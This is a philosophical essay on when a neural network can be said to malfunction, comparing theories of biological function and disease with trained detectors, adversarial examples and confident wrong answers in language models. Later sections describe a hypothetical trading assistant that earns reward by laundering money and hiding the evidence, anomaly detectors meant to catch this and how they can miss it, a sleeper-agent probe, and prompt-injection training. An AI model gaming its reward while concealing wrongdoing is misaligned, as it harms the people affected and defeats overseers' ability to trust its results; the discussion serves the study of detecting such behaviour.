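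A damaged file is a harder case. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for weights, changing a single bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could ruin the network's output. Floridi and colleagues discuss the similar case of a scratched CD that corrupts one instruction of a program, and they lean towards blaming the hardware. Yet if someone copies the damaged weights to a working computer, the output will still be bad. The fault is now in the file, which does its job worse than other copies. They could reply that the file is no longer a copy of the same model, but by that reasoning a screwdriver with a broken tip would no longer be a screwdriver.

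### Flaws that every copy shares

Whether a model is malfunctioning is more disputable when training itself puts the flaw into the weights. In the housework example, every copy of the fine-tuned model has the same overactive villain feature, so no copy is worse than the others and, on the design-error argument, none is malfunctioning. Floridi and colleagues could at most say that the model malfunctions positively as a type, because the original model could answer the same questions without sounding menacing.

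But they also allow types to be tokens of higher types, which changes the result for trained networks. Consider again the 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, one of which never developed a horse feature. Each network is a type, with its own weights and any number of copies. All 20 are also tokens of a higher type, networks produced by the same training recipe. Unlike copies of a program, these networks differ even when the hardware works and everyone has followed the recipe. The network without the horse feature recognises horses less well than we can justifiably expect of networks made this way, so it meets the paper's definition of a negative malfunction.

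The starting weights are part of the design in the sense that using them again with the same data and settings should produce nearly the same network. A defender of the argument might point this out, but nobody chose the weights for what they would lead to, just as a factory doesn't choose which of its thermometers will have a bubble in the glass.

Engineers could make the same comparison for the menacing model by repeating the fine-tuning many times with different random choices. If nearly every run produced a model that threatens people who ask about housework, the recipe would be at fault, and the design-error argument would fit the case better. If only one run in twenty did, that model would be worse than the recipe normally produces, and the engineers would have good reason to call it defective.

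## When is a wrong representation a malfunction and not just a mistake?

A model may give bad answers because it is defective, but a model without defects can also give bad answers in unsuitable conditions. A heart packed in a cold box for transplantation isn't pumping blood, yet nothing is wrong with the heart. Sullivan-Bissett (2024), in *Monothematic delusions are misfunctioning beliefs*, calls this kind of failure a misfunction. She contrasts it with Holt-Oram syndrome, in which mutations in a single gene cause heart defects before birth. A heart with such a defect may fail to pump properly even in a living body, which is plausibly a malfunction.

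Sullivan-Bissett says a part "misfunctions" when it fails to perform its function because the conditions are wrong, whereas Floridi and colleagues use the word for an unwanted side effect.

### Normal conditions

To apply this distinction, we need to know which conditions are the right ones. Millikan calls them Normal, with a capital N, to distinguish them from conditions that are merely common. Very few sperm reach an egg, so reaching one is statistically unusual. But sperm have tails because some of their predecessors did reach eggs, and the circumstances in which they did so are Normal.

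Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, explains why the definition has to refer to history. A mouse is disposed to run away from cats, but not under water, at 1,000 °F, or just after swallowing cyanide, so any description of its dispositions assumes some background conditions. Millikan concludes that these have to be the conditions mice were in when their dispositions actually helped them to survive. Choosing "the conditions in which the mouse works properly" would be circular. Choosing the average conditions for mice would also fail, because if someone threw every mouse except one into outer space, the average conditions would be those of outer space, where the remaining mouse's main disposition would be to explode. The best possible conditions won't do either, since they would include a world without cats.

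For a network's parts, the corresponding conditions are those in which their activity helped to lower the loss during training. If a farmer takes a horse detector trained on daylight pictures and uses it at a paddock gate, where nine in ten of its pictures are dark, darkness still isn't a Normal condition for the detector, even though it is common at the gate.

A part can also do everything right internally and still fail. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, describes male hoverflies, which hover in one place and dart off to intercept passing females. The angle of the turn depends only on the image on the fly's retina:

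turn = a − v/10 ± 180°.

Here a is how far the image is from the centre, in degrees, and v is its speed in degrees per second. If a is 60 and v is 100, the fly should turn by 130° in the direction away from the image. Following this rule depends mostly on the fly's nerves and muscles working, but catching a female also depends on the wind and on whether the thing it saw was a female. Hoverflies also chase pebbles and distant birds, and a fly that chases a bird has followed its retinal rule perfectly even though the rule's purpose is to catch females.

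According to Sullivan-Bissett, Millikan holds that a device malfunctions only when its own constitution is abnormal. Millikan thinks most failures of cognition aren't malfunctions, because they come from outside conditions.

### Misprints and delusions

Suppose a careful reader forms a false belief because a misprint in a reputable encyclopedia has reversed the meaning of an entry. Sullivan-Bissett assumes that our mechanisms for forming beliefs have the function of producing true ones, so here they have failed. But she finds no fault in how they worked. She classes the failure as a misfunction, not a malfunction, because the mechanisms developed in an environment with few accidentally unreliable sources that looked reliable.

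Sullivan-Bissett makes a similar argument about monothematic delusions, which are bizarre beliefs on a single theme, often in people whose other beliefs are unremarkable. In the Capgras delusion, for example, someone believes that an impostor has replaced a person close to them. People with this delusion lack the usual emotional response when they look at that person, and researchers have traced this to brain damage. Sullivan-Bissett accepts that the damage may well be a malfunction, but she locates it in the mechanisms that produce the experience. The mechanisms that turn experiences into beliefs work badly only because they receive an input they were never selected to handle, just as lungs can work badly because the heart is defective.

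Two-factor theories of delusion hold that there is a second fault, in how the person forms or evaluates beliefs. One candidate is a tendency to jump to conclusions. In a standard test, participants know that two jars hold beads of two colours, one in a ratio of 80 to 20 and the other 20 to 80. The experimenter draws beads from one jar, and participants say when they are confident which jar it is. In some studies, people with delusions asked for fewer beads before deciding. But Sullivan-Bissett finds little evidence of this bias in monothematic delusions. She also cites work by Sulik and colleagues in which the link between the bias and delusion-like beliefs shrank or vanished once the researchers excluded careless participants.

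Another candidate is damage to a mechanism in the right frontal lobe that evaluates beliefs. Sullivan-Bissett replies that damage is not necessarily malfunction, since a thumb with a papercut may still move well enough. She also cites evidence that people with delusions can evaluate beliefs. One man with the Capgras delusion, asked what he would think if someone told him his story, said he would find it "extremely hard to believe". Others eventually give up their delusions, partly because of contrary evidence.

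People with delusions may still reason badly. We all miscount, forget things and misapply rules of inference, sometimes in ordinary circumstances, and Sullivan-Bissett is willing to call such errors everyday malfunctions. An abnormal malfunction is a failure of function that is also statistically abnormal, meaning that it doesn't occur in ordinary belief formation. She thinks that delusions may involve everyday malfunctions, but that nobody has shown that they involve abnormal ones. Miyazono and others call delusions malfunctioning beliefs, but this label distinguishes them from ordinary mistakes only if delusions involve abnormal malfunctions.

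The best reply is that some people have the strange experience without the delusion. Some patients with frontal damage lose their emotional response to familiar faces but never come to believe in impostors. If the experience were the only thing wrong, it would be hard to explain why only some people develop the delusion. A two-factor theorist can say that people with the delusion have also lost the ability to reject an idea that others would dismiss. Nie (2025) argues in *One-Factor versus Two-Factor Theory of Delusion* that the evidence favours the two-factor theory. The man who could see how implausible his story was may not be a counterexample, because a damaged mechanism could still work well on other people's stories.

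Sullivan-Bissett's side can answer that people within the normal range reason in very different ways, so the same experience needn't lead them all to the same belief. The two groups of patients seem to differ in something besides the experience, but that difference may not be a malfunction. To find out, we would have to know whether people with delusions evaluate their beliefs worse than healthy people would with the same experience. Researchers can't easily test this, because they can't give healthy volunteers the experience.

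The corresponding test is possible in a network. Suppose fine-tuning has made a model give odd answers, and we want to know whether its later layers are at fault. We could copy the activations from its early layers into the original model and let the original's later layers finish the computation. If the answers are just as odd, the fine-tuned model's later layers are probably handling their input no worse than the original's would.

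### An invented horse detector

Suppose developers train a horse detector on daylight photographs, half of which show horses. They then test it on new photographs with the same proportion of horses. It is right on 970 of 1,000 daylight photographs and 600 of 1,000 night photographs. Later, a storage fault corrupts some of its weights, and it is right on only 700 of the same 1,000 daylight photographs.

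Most of the 400 night errors are misfunctions. The detector succeeded in training, when it had good light, and it fails at night with the same weights. But it would probably have misclassified some of these animals in daylight too. If it gets 3% of daylight pictures wrong, then about 30 of the 400 errors may have nothing to do with the dark. The developers could check by photographing the same animals in the same poses during the day.

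The corrupted detector gets 300 daylight pictures wrong. Corruption caused between 270 and 300 of these errors, depending on how many of the detector's 30 original errors remain. The new errors are malfunctions because the light is still good and the weights have changed for the worse. Some of the 700 right answers may also be malfunctions. If the corrupted detector now answers "horse" to almost anything with legs, it is right about some horses only by coincidence, as the stuck thermometer is in a room at 20 °C.

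The 30 original daylight errors are harder to classify, because the light was good and nobody had damaged the weights. The conditions may still not have been Normal, since "daylight" only roughly describes what the detector needs. For example, a fence may hide the animal's legs in 12 of the 30 pictures. The developers can test this by covering the legs in pictures that the detector gets right. If the detector then fails, its successes depended on visible legs, and the 12 errors are misfunctions. But the developers can't call conditions abNormal just because the detector failed in them. If they did, no undamaged detector could fail in Normal conditions, and "Normal" would have the circular meaning that Millikan rejects.

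Suppose another five pictures are so blurred that nobody could tell what they show. That leaves 13 clear pictures of animals in good light. We could call the detector's errors on these everyday malfunctions, like miscounting. Sullivan-Bissett suggests that some everyday errors may reflect the limits of a system that evolution never made perfect, and this seems closer to the detector's case than the tiredness and hunger she also mentions. A detector with fixed weights doesn't get tired, and if it computes its answers the same way each time, it will get the same 13 pictures wrong whenever it sees them.

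Millikan's imaginary hoverfly with a blind spot is a good model for these errors. Because of the way its nervous system has to work, every healthy fly of this kind fails to react when an image crosses its retina at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Millikan holds that the fly still has the purpose of following the general rule, because its ancestors reproduced only when they followed it. A fly that doesn't react to a female whose image moves at that speed has therefore failed to fulfill this purpose. But it is built just as its ancestors were, so nothing in it is abnormal by her standard for malfunction. The conditions are also hard to blame, because the female passed in the ordinary way.

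The 13 errors seem to be failures of this sort. If so, malfunction and misfunction don't cover every way a part can fail, because a sound part can also reach the limit of its design in good conditions. This diagnosis depends on the detector's weights being sound, and so far we know only that nobody has damaged them since training.

### Abnormal compared with what?

To call part of a network abnormal, we need something other than the network's own weights to compare it with. A mechanic can compare a car with its drawings, and a doctor can compare a heart with other hearts, but a network has no design apart from its weights.

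An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, is enough to diagnose the corrupted detector. The engineers can find the weights that changed, restore the old values and check whether the errors disappear. But ordinary training also changes weights, and it can make a network worse at one thing while making it better at another. Suppose the developers train the original detector further on night photographs, and its correct answers fall from 970 to 940 on daylight pictures but rise from 600 to 900 on night ones. We would probably call this a trade-off and not damage, but we couldn't tell which it was from the daylight scores alone. Checkpoints also don't help with a fault that was there from the start, like the heart defects in Holt-Oram syndrome, because there is no healthy earlier version.

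Other training runs can reveal a fault of that kind, as with the one network in 20 that never developed a horse feature. We can also use them to learn more about the 13 clear pictures. Suppose the developers train another 19 detectors from the same recipe. If all 20 fail on the same picture, the cause is probably the picture or the recipe. If only one fails on it, the cause is in that detector's weights, but the failure is weak evidence of a malfunction because each of the others may have a dozen failures of its own, just as healthy people differ in which faces they find hard to remember.

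Comparing runs of the same recipe can't reveal a fault that they all share. Suppose the developers mislabelled every grey horse in the training set as a donkey, so all 20 detectors learned to ignore grey horses. Millikan discusses a similar case in rats, which learn to avoid a taste if they fall ill soon after eating something with it. If a rat eats soap and then happens to fall ill from an infection, it will avoid soap. If it had eaten corn instead, it would avoid corn and might starve. Millikan argues that the rat still acquires the purpose of following the rule it has learned, because its learning mechanism worked as it should. By the same reasoning, the detectors aren't malfunctioning when they ignore grey horses, because training worked properly on bad labels. The remedy is to correct the labels and train again.

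The easiest comparison is with the same circuit on other inputs, because it needs only the finished weights. A circuit is a group of connected components that carries out some step of the computation. The detector's 970 successes in daylight are good evidence that its weights can recognise horses, so its night errors probably come from the dark. Sullivan-Bissett's point about the man who could judge his own story is evidence of the same kind, and both depend on which cases we test. The corrupted detector also works on 700 daylight pictures, and someone who tested it only on those would think it was sound. To choose fair test inputs, we need to know which conditions are Normal, and we can't learn that from the finished weights.

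A developer with saved checkpoints can often show that part of a model is damaged, and one who can repeat the training can find some faults that were there from the start. Someone who has downloaded only the weights can usually show only that a part fails on certain inputs.

All of these comparisons also require deciding what counts as the part. Suppose the storage fault corrupted only the detector's first layer. The detector as a whole is malfunctioning, but its later layers are intact and receiving activations unlike any they received in training. For them, the broken first layer is an abNormal condition. Sullivan-Bissett's view of delusions relies on a similar boundary between perception and belief, and she acknowledges that predictive coding theories deny that this boundary is sharp. In a network the boundary may be even less clear, because training adjusts all the layers together and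 nothing marks where perception of the animal ends and judgment about what it is begins.

### Unfamiliar pictures and misleading prompts

An input is abNormal when it differs from the training data in a way that removes something the network's past successes depended on. Difference alone isn't enough, because every new photograph differs from the training photographs in some respects, and we train networks to work on new inputs. A horse detector trained on summer photographs may work well on a brown horse in the snow. If it fails on a white horse in the snow, and its successes depended on contrast between the animal and the background, the failure is a misfunction. If it also fails on brown horses in the snow when the contrast is good, we need a different explanation.

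Misleading text in a prompt is closer to the misprinted encyclopedia. Suppose a nurse pastes a leaflet into a chatbot and asks what dose of a drug to give. The leaflet misprints 5 mg as 50 mg, and the chatbot answers "50 mg". The chatbot has succeeded if its function is to report what the leaflet states, but it has failed if its function is to give the correct dose. That failure is a misfunction as long as the documents in its training were mostly reliable on such matters.

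Sullivan-Bissett remarks that if our environment had been full of misleading sources, we might have become more discerning. Developers can create such an environment on purpose, for example by training a chatbot to ignore instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page (prompt injection). If a chatbot without this training follows a hidden instruction, we can blame the abNormal prompt. After the training, such prompts are among the conditions in which the chatbot's successes came about, so we can no longer blame them for a failure. The chatbot may have failed because the attack was of a new kind, because it reached a limit of its design, or because something damaged its weights.

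### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gives the wrong answer. An attacker can leave the network's weights alone and change the picture so as to raise the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Here x is the list of pixel values and ∇ₓL gives the slope of the loss for each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, and ε is a small number that sets how far each pixel moves.

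Many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. If an attacker moves every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. That may be enough to change the answer from "horse" to "cow", although no pixel looks noticeably different.

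The detector's weights are undamaged, and its training included no images computed to defeat it. This suggests a misfunction, which is still a kind of failure. But there is some evidence that the network may instead be responding correctly to something people can't see.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered pictures to make a network misclassify them, then relabelled the pictures with the network's wrong answers. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone, and it did well on unaltered pictures with correct labels. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to identify real cats.

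Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, takes such results to suggest that networks detect features in these inputs that are useful for prediction but that people can't interpret. He asks whether these features are worth investigating scientifically or are artefacts of how networks process data. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, distinguishes a network that relies on subtle features that don't hold beyond its training and test data from one that relies on features that do generalise but that no human has a concept for. Researchers call the first case the Clever Hans problem, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. So a scientist who can't recognise what a network is responding to shouldn't assume that it has made an error.

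An adversarial picture can produce an error even if the pattern in it is real. The hoverfly that chases a bird reacts correctly to the image on its retina, but there is no female there. Similarly, a network may react correctly to a pattern that usually accompanies cats when an attacker has added it to a picture of a dog. The network's state is true if it represents the pattern, but false if it represents a cat. In the second case, the failure is a misfunction, because the attacker has separated the pattern from the animals it accompanied in training.

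Some adversarial examples may not involve a real pattern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes much of the problem to the way networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, where activity along one direction also registers slightly along others, and an attacker can combine many of these slight effects. In small artificial models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed how easily an attack succeeded. Training the models to resist attacks also reduced superposition, and they report the same effect in the image classifier ResNet18. These results are evidence that interference contributes to the problem, but the pair ran the more direct test, changing superposition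 and measuring resistance, only on the small models.

If interference explains a particular failure, the network isn't detecting anything about cats in the altered picture. Its weakness is more like the hoverfly's blind spot. It results from packing many features into limited space, and ordinary pictures may rarely expose it. The weights are still as training left them, whereas an attacker who produced the same wrong answer by tampering with them would have caused a malfunction.

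## Is an unusual internal state a malfunctioning one?

Engineers could diagnose the corrupted horse detector because they had an uncorrupted copy to compare it with. Without such a copy, they may look for rare states instead. A state can be rare without being defective, as with the feature for a script that almost nobody writes. But one theory of disease defines malfunction partly in statistical terms.

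Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, defines disease without any reference to what people value. His biostatistical theory has four parts:

1. The reference class is a natural class of organisms that share one functional design. In practice it is one age group of one sex of one species.
2. A part's normal function is the contribution it typically makes, in members of that class, to their own survival and reproduction.
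3. A member of the class is healthy if each of its parts is ready to perform all its normal functions, when the typical occasion arises, with at least typical efficiency.
4. A disease is a type of internal state that lowers one of these abilities below typical efficiency.

"Typical efficiency" covers the central part of the distribution and everything above it, and Boorse admits that its lower limit is a matter of convention. Suppose kidneys in some class clear an average of 100 units of waste an hour, with a standard deviation of 15, and doctors set the limit two standard deviations below the average, at 70. A kidney that clears 65 units is then diseased, while one that clears 135 is healthy even though it is just as unusual.

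Rarity therefore matters only when a part performs its function unusually poorly. Red hair, for example, is uncommon but doesn't impair any function. Boorse also denies that a part can perform its function too much. The thyroid's function is to secrete the right amount of hormone, so an overactive thyroid performs it badly. We could describe the overactive villain feature in the same way.

The theory also distinguishes people who perform alike. Imagine two men who can't lift a heavy weight. One has ordinary muscles, while the other would be strong if he didn't have Addison's disease, which reduces the output of his adrenal glands. Boorse counts only the second as diseased, because one of his parts works less well than is typical. A small, sound model and a large, damaged one might also get the same score on a test, and we would have to examine their internals to tell them apart. To apply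 the theory to networks, we would have to replace survival and reproduction with another goal, such as a low training loss or what people use the model for.

### Typical of which group?

Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, objects that Boorse's theory gives the right answers only if we choose the right reference classes. If we compare very heavy drinkers only with one another, their damaged livers function normally for the class, so they count as healthy under the theory. We can't exclude this class on the grounds that its members are ill, because the theory is supposed to determine who is ill.

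Boorse asks for classes that are natural and uniform in design, but Kingma argues that these words don't pick out the classes he wants. Frequency doesn't identify them, because queen bees are a legitimate class despite being rare, and short-sighted people are common but aren't one. Uniformity and a genetic basis don't identify them either, because people with a genetic syndrome can match people of one sex on both.

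Kingma's main example is homosexuality. Under Boorse's reference classes, it counts as a disease because it interferes with typical reproductive function, although he denies that this makes it bad or in need of treatment. If we add sexual orientation to those classes, homosexuality counts as normal. Kingma thinks no empirical fact favours one set of classes over the other, so the choice is a value judgement.

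Kingma expects Boorse to reply that his classes are the ones relevant to health, and that other classes would define some other concept. Choosing to build with wood instead of concrete is a value judgement, but that doesn't make "wood" an evaluative word. She accepts this but answers that the theory then can't settle disputed cases, because choosing the classes already requires deciding those cases.

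According to *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture* (2022), Boorse has also replied that there are no examples of clinicians choosing other reference classes, but the paper argues that the way doctors define osteoporosis is one. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) adds that doctors who diagnose low bone density in children adjust the comparison group using what they already know about health and disease. If so, medical practice contains some of the circularity that Kingma describes. *Health and Reference Classes* (2020) defends Boorse by arguing that the circularity charge demands too much of a theory.

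Jakub Wiśniewski proposed a value-free rule that admits a natural class only if its shared features don't lower its members' chances of surviving and reproducing below the species average. Kingma points out in *A Note on Being Healthy* that women outlive men in nearly all societies, so the rule might exclude men as a class.

### Faults that everyone has

The other standard objection concerns diseases that everyone has. If polluted air irritated everybody's lungs, irritated lungs would be typical, and Boorse's four-part definition would count them as healthy.

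Boorse replies, first, that each part has to work as that part typically does. Nearly everyone may have tooth decay somewhere, but in different places, so a decayed spot still does worse than the same spot in most mouths. This doesn't help with lung irritation, which is spread evenly, so his second reply is to add a clause that counts any limitation caused by the environment as a disease, however common. He accepts that, even with this clause, there can be no universal genetic disease, and that normal ageing isn't a disease, although some medical texts list it as one.

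He later went further and said that tooth decay is normal, according to *The dental anomaly*. That paper questions whether tooth decay is universal, since a survey found obvious decay in just over a third of adults in the United Kingdom.

Neither of Boorse's replies transfers easily to networks. The 20 detectors ignore grey horses because the developers labelled every grey horse as a donkey. To apply the first reply to these detectors, we would have to match places in one network with places in another, but separately trained networks may not correspond in this way.

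The second reply depends on whether training data are part of a network's environment. Pollution acts on a body whose design comes largely from its genes, but training data supply much of a network's design. All 20 detectors have a disease if the wrong labels are like pollution, but none of them does if the labels are like genes.

The developers could instead compare the 20 detectors with others trained on corrected labels. They would have to assume that the original labels were wrong, which is easy to defend here because whether a grey horse is a horse doesn't depend on anyone's values. It would be harder to defend if the shared trait were a habit of giving long answers, which some users like and others don't.

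### Four comparisons, several verdicts

Suppose now that the labels are right and one detector recognises 90% of grey horses. The result looks good or bad depending on the comparison:

| Compared with | Horses recognised | The detector looks |
|---|---|---|
| Its own results on brown horses | 98% | poor |
| An earlier checkpoint, on grey horses | 70% | improved |
| 19 other runs of the same recipe, on grey horses | 88–92% | typical |
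| Another model family, on grey horses | 97% | poor |

Boorse's demand for a uniform design favours comparing the detector with the 19 other runs. He says that being unable to regrow a severed limb isn't a disease in humans, but would be in a species whose members normally could. By the same reasoning, a detector isn't defective just because a different kind of detector does better. The other family's results are still informative because they show that the failures are avoidable and may lead the developers to a fault in their recipe.

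Choosing the comparison group is harder for models than for animals. Boorse can rely on natural selection to keep the members of a species alike, but developers change model designs on purpose. A company could make a poor detector look normal by comparing it only with "detectors trained on a small budget", just as heavy drinkers could be compared only with each other. Few developers train a large model 20 times, so in practice the comparison is often with the same model's activations on other inputs.

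### How far is an activation from the usual ones?

To make that comparison, an engineer can record the activations for a reference set of inputs and measure how far a new activation lies from them. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance, named after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis:

d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)].

Here h is the new activation and μ is the average of the reference activations, so h − μ lists the differences between them. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each entry varies across the reference set and how strongly each pair of entries varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to differences in directions where the reference activations vary a lot and more weight where they vary little. The superscript ᵀ turns the column of differences into a row, so the product is a single number.

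With only one entry, Σ is the variance σ², and the formula reduces to

d = |h − μ| / σ,

which is the number of standard deviations between the new value and the average. Suppose the horse feature has an average strength of 2.0 on daylight photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. On a new photograph its strength is 3.5. The distance is 1.5 / 0.5 = 3, and an engineer who investigates everything beyond 2.5 would flag it.

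But suppose the photograph was taken at night, and the feature's average on night photographs is 3.0, again with a standard deviation of 0.5. The distance from that average is 1. If the reference set is half daylight and half night, the average is 2.5, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the distance is about 1.4. The engineer would flag the state when comparing it with daylight photographs and ignore it in the other two comparisons, although nothing in the network has changed.

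When a representation has several entries, the measure can also detect unusual combinations of values. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are at 1, the distance is about 1.0. If one is at 1 and the other at −1, it is about 4.5, although neither value is unusual alone.

Distance from the average doesn't measure how well a part works. Boorse considered defining disease as abnormal structure but rejected the idea because superior functioning can also involve unusual structure. Likewise, an activation may be far from the average because the network has recognised something difficult and rare, or because an experimenter has put it there. A broken part can also have an average activation. If a fault fixes the horse feature at its daylight average of 2.0, its distance from that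 average is zero on every photograph, whether or not there is a horse.

A better test based on Boorse's account would measure the feature's efficiency, for instance how often it fires when a picture contains a horse and doesn't fire when there isn't one. But an engineer would need labelled pictures and would have to know what the feature is for, while they can compute the distance without either.

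### The usual output for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection addresses the worry that a model has produced a good-looking output in an unusual way. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, states the problem informally. A network N gets a high average reward over a distribution of inputs D, as scored by a reward model R, a program that rates N's outputs. N then gets a high reward on a new input, x*. The problem is to determine whether N got this reward for the same reasons as it did on D.

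Neyman illustrates the idea with a small program that takes three positive whole numbers, a, b and c, and accepts them if

max(a, b) = max(b, c).

The program usually accepts an input because b is the largest number, as in 3, 9, 5, where both sides equal 9. It also accepts 7, 2, 7, but there both sides equal 7 because a and c happen to be the same. The output alone doesn't show which reason applied.

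Neyman's more practical example is a financial assistant. Its reward model checks that its actions look legal and rewards it for making a profit. On all the inputs in D, the assistant earns its reward by trading well. On a new input, it might earn its reward by laundering money and hiding the evidence. Neyman argues that we can't in general expect to catch this from the assistant's inputs and outputs, because an advanced reward model would already have taken them into account. We may have to look at the network's internal computation to detect it.

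His proposed solution is to learn an explanation of the network's success while the network is training. The explanation consists of features φ₁, …, φₘ, and an estimator G uses them to predict the reward. G should predict a high average reward on D. The engineer then asks it to predict the reward on the new input and flags the input if

R(x*, N(x*)) is high, but G(R(x*, N(x*)) | φ₁, …, φₘ) is low.

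The low estimate means that the reasons for the network's success on D don't account for its success here.

G is hypothetical. Neyman wants its estimates to average correctly over cases and to be consistent with any proof it receives. He shows that no fast algorithm can do both and also keep every probability estimate between 0 and 1, unless two classes of computing problem that most experts believe to be different turn out to be the same. Until someone finds a satisfactory estimator, engineers have to use cruder methods, such as the Mahalanobis distance.

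Even a perfect detector of this kind would get some cases wrong if it were used to detect malfunctions. It would flag the program for accepting 7, 2, 7, although the program follows its rule correctly and only its reason is unusual. It would also flag a trading assistant that made a profit in a new and entirely honest way. Conversely, it could miss a malfunction, which is the problem of universal disease with inputs in place of people. If the assistant was already laundering money on some inputs in D, the explanation could include laundering among the usual reasons, and the detector would not flag it.

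A detector's detection rate is the share of faulty states that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound states that it flags. Suppose these rates are 95% and 1%, and 20 of 100,000 inputs produce a faulty state. The detector will flag 19 of the 20 faulty states, along with about 1,000 sound ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged states are faulty, so a flag is a reason to investigate a state but doesn't establish that it is faulty.

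An AUROC, like the one for the sleeper-agent probe, doesn't give these rates directly. It is the share of random pairs of one triggered and one ordinary input in which the triggered input scores higher, and the number of false alarms depends on the cut-off the engineer chooses. That probe was also designed to detect a particular kind of state, which is easier than detecting any unusual state.

### Confident and wrong

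In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply a statistical standard to belief-like outputs. They call a false answer a delusion if the model's confidence in it is abnormally high, meaning above its average confidence in its correct answers to the same set of questions. They call other false answers hallucinations.

They measured confidence in three main ways: the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, how often it repeated the answer when asked again, and its own judgement of whether the answer was right. They tested Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with up to 72 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

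Llama-3.1-8B, for example, answered 28.8% of the TriviaQA questions wrongly. Of these errors, 25.5% counted as delusions when confidence was measured by word probabilities, 20.1% when it was measured by repetition, and 69.1% when the model gave its answer and then stated its confidence as a percentage in a second step. For Mistral-7B, the figures ranged from 17.1% to 92.0%. The wrong answers were the same under each measure, so whether an answer counts as a delusion depends heavily on how researchers measure confidence.

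The delusions were also more persistent. When a prompt allowed Llama-3.1-8B to say "I don't know", it did so for 18.8% of its hallucinations and only 4.3% of its delusions. Fine-tuning on a set in which a tenth of the examples taught it to say "I don't know" raised these figures to 43.9% and 21.7%. When nine tenths of the examples taught this, the model rejected nearly all of both, but it also rejected 93.4% of the questions overall. Models that had a chance to reconsider their answers also stuck to delusions more often than to hallucinations.

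None of this shows that high confidence is a malfunction. Imagine a model whose confidence is exactly right. It answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right, and it answers another 1,000 with 50% confidence and gets 500 right. Its average confidence in its correct answers is

(900 × 0.9 + 500 × 0.5) / 1,400 ≈ 0.76.

The 100 wrong answers at 90% confidence are above this threshold, so a sixth of the model's 600 errors count as delusions. But the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, and a perfectly calibrated model gets one in ten answers wrong at 90% confidence.

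We should also expect delusions to persist in a model that is working properly. A model told to refuse when it is unsure should give up its least confident answers first, and it holds its delusions with high confidence. Xu and colleagues' results are better evidence that the confidence measures capture something that affects the model's behaviour than that this something is malfunctioning.

Poor calibration would be stronger evidence of a fault. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, while other models trained the same way are right on 90% of theirs. Its confidence then predicts its accuracy less well than is typical of its class, which is close to what Boorse means by disease. Xu and colleagues' threshold doesn't test for this, because it compares a model's wrong answers only with the same model's correct ones.

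They also trained models on questions about fictional entities to investigate where delusions come from. Wrong answers in the training data produced more delusions when they agreed with each other than when they varied. This resembles the case of the mislabelled grey horses, where training worked properly on bad data.

But some delusions appeared even when every training answer was correct. There were 206 among 30,271 questions, and each had an average of 27 similar questions in the training data that shared an answer. Xu and colleagues think these neighbours interfered with learning. When they removed such data and retrained, the error rate fell from 6.8% to 3.8%, and delusions fell from 0.7% of all answers to 0.1%. Some of the improvement may have come from removing difficult questions along with their neighbours.

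If interference is the cause, the model treated a question like others that resembled it, which usually leads to the right answer. In Sullivan-Bissett's terms, the resulting error might be an everyday malfunction. The psychiatric name suggests an abnormal malfunction. To show that it is abnormal, researchers would need to find that other models of the same kind don't make such errors with the same confidence.

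## Does a malfunction have to be harmful?

Psychiatrists who call a belief a delusion usually mean that it is both faulty and bad for someone. The confident wrong answers that Xu and colleagues call delusions may be neither. Jerome Wakefield, an American philosopher of psychiatry, separates the two ideas in his harmful dysfunction analysis. According to *Defining mental disorder. Exploring the 'natural function' approach*, he counts a condition as a disorder only if it "causes some harm or deprivation of benefit to the person", judged by the standards of that person's culture. It must also involve a malfunction, which he calls a dysfunction, where some process fails to do what natural selection designed it to do. On this account, a malfunction can be harmless, but then it isn't a disorder.

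Wakefield separates the two requirements because he thinks that whether a process has failed at its function is a factual question for science, while whether the result is harmful is a value judgement. In *The concept of mental disorder* (2007), he places his view between accounts that treat disorder as a social and political concept and those that treat it as strictly factual.

*Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* explains that each requirement prevents a different mistake. If departing from a scientific standard were enough for a disorder, people without any suffering or impairment could get a diagnosis. If a bad effect were enough, a society could treat any behaviour it disliked as an illness. In 1851, for example, the physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that slaves who ran away had a disease. Slave owners thought running away was bad, but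 nothing in the people who ran had failed to work.

*Delusions in the Two-Factor Theory* (Lancellotta and Bortolotti, 2020) applies the rival accounts to beliefs. A belief is pathological on a naturalist account such as Boorse's if it comes from a malfunctioning process, and on a normativist account if it causes harm. Wakefield's hybrid account requires both.

### Harmless diseases

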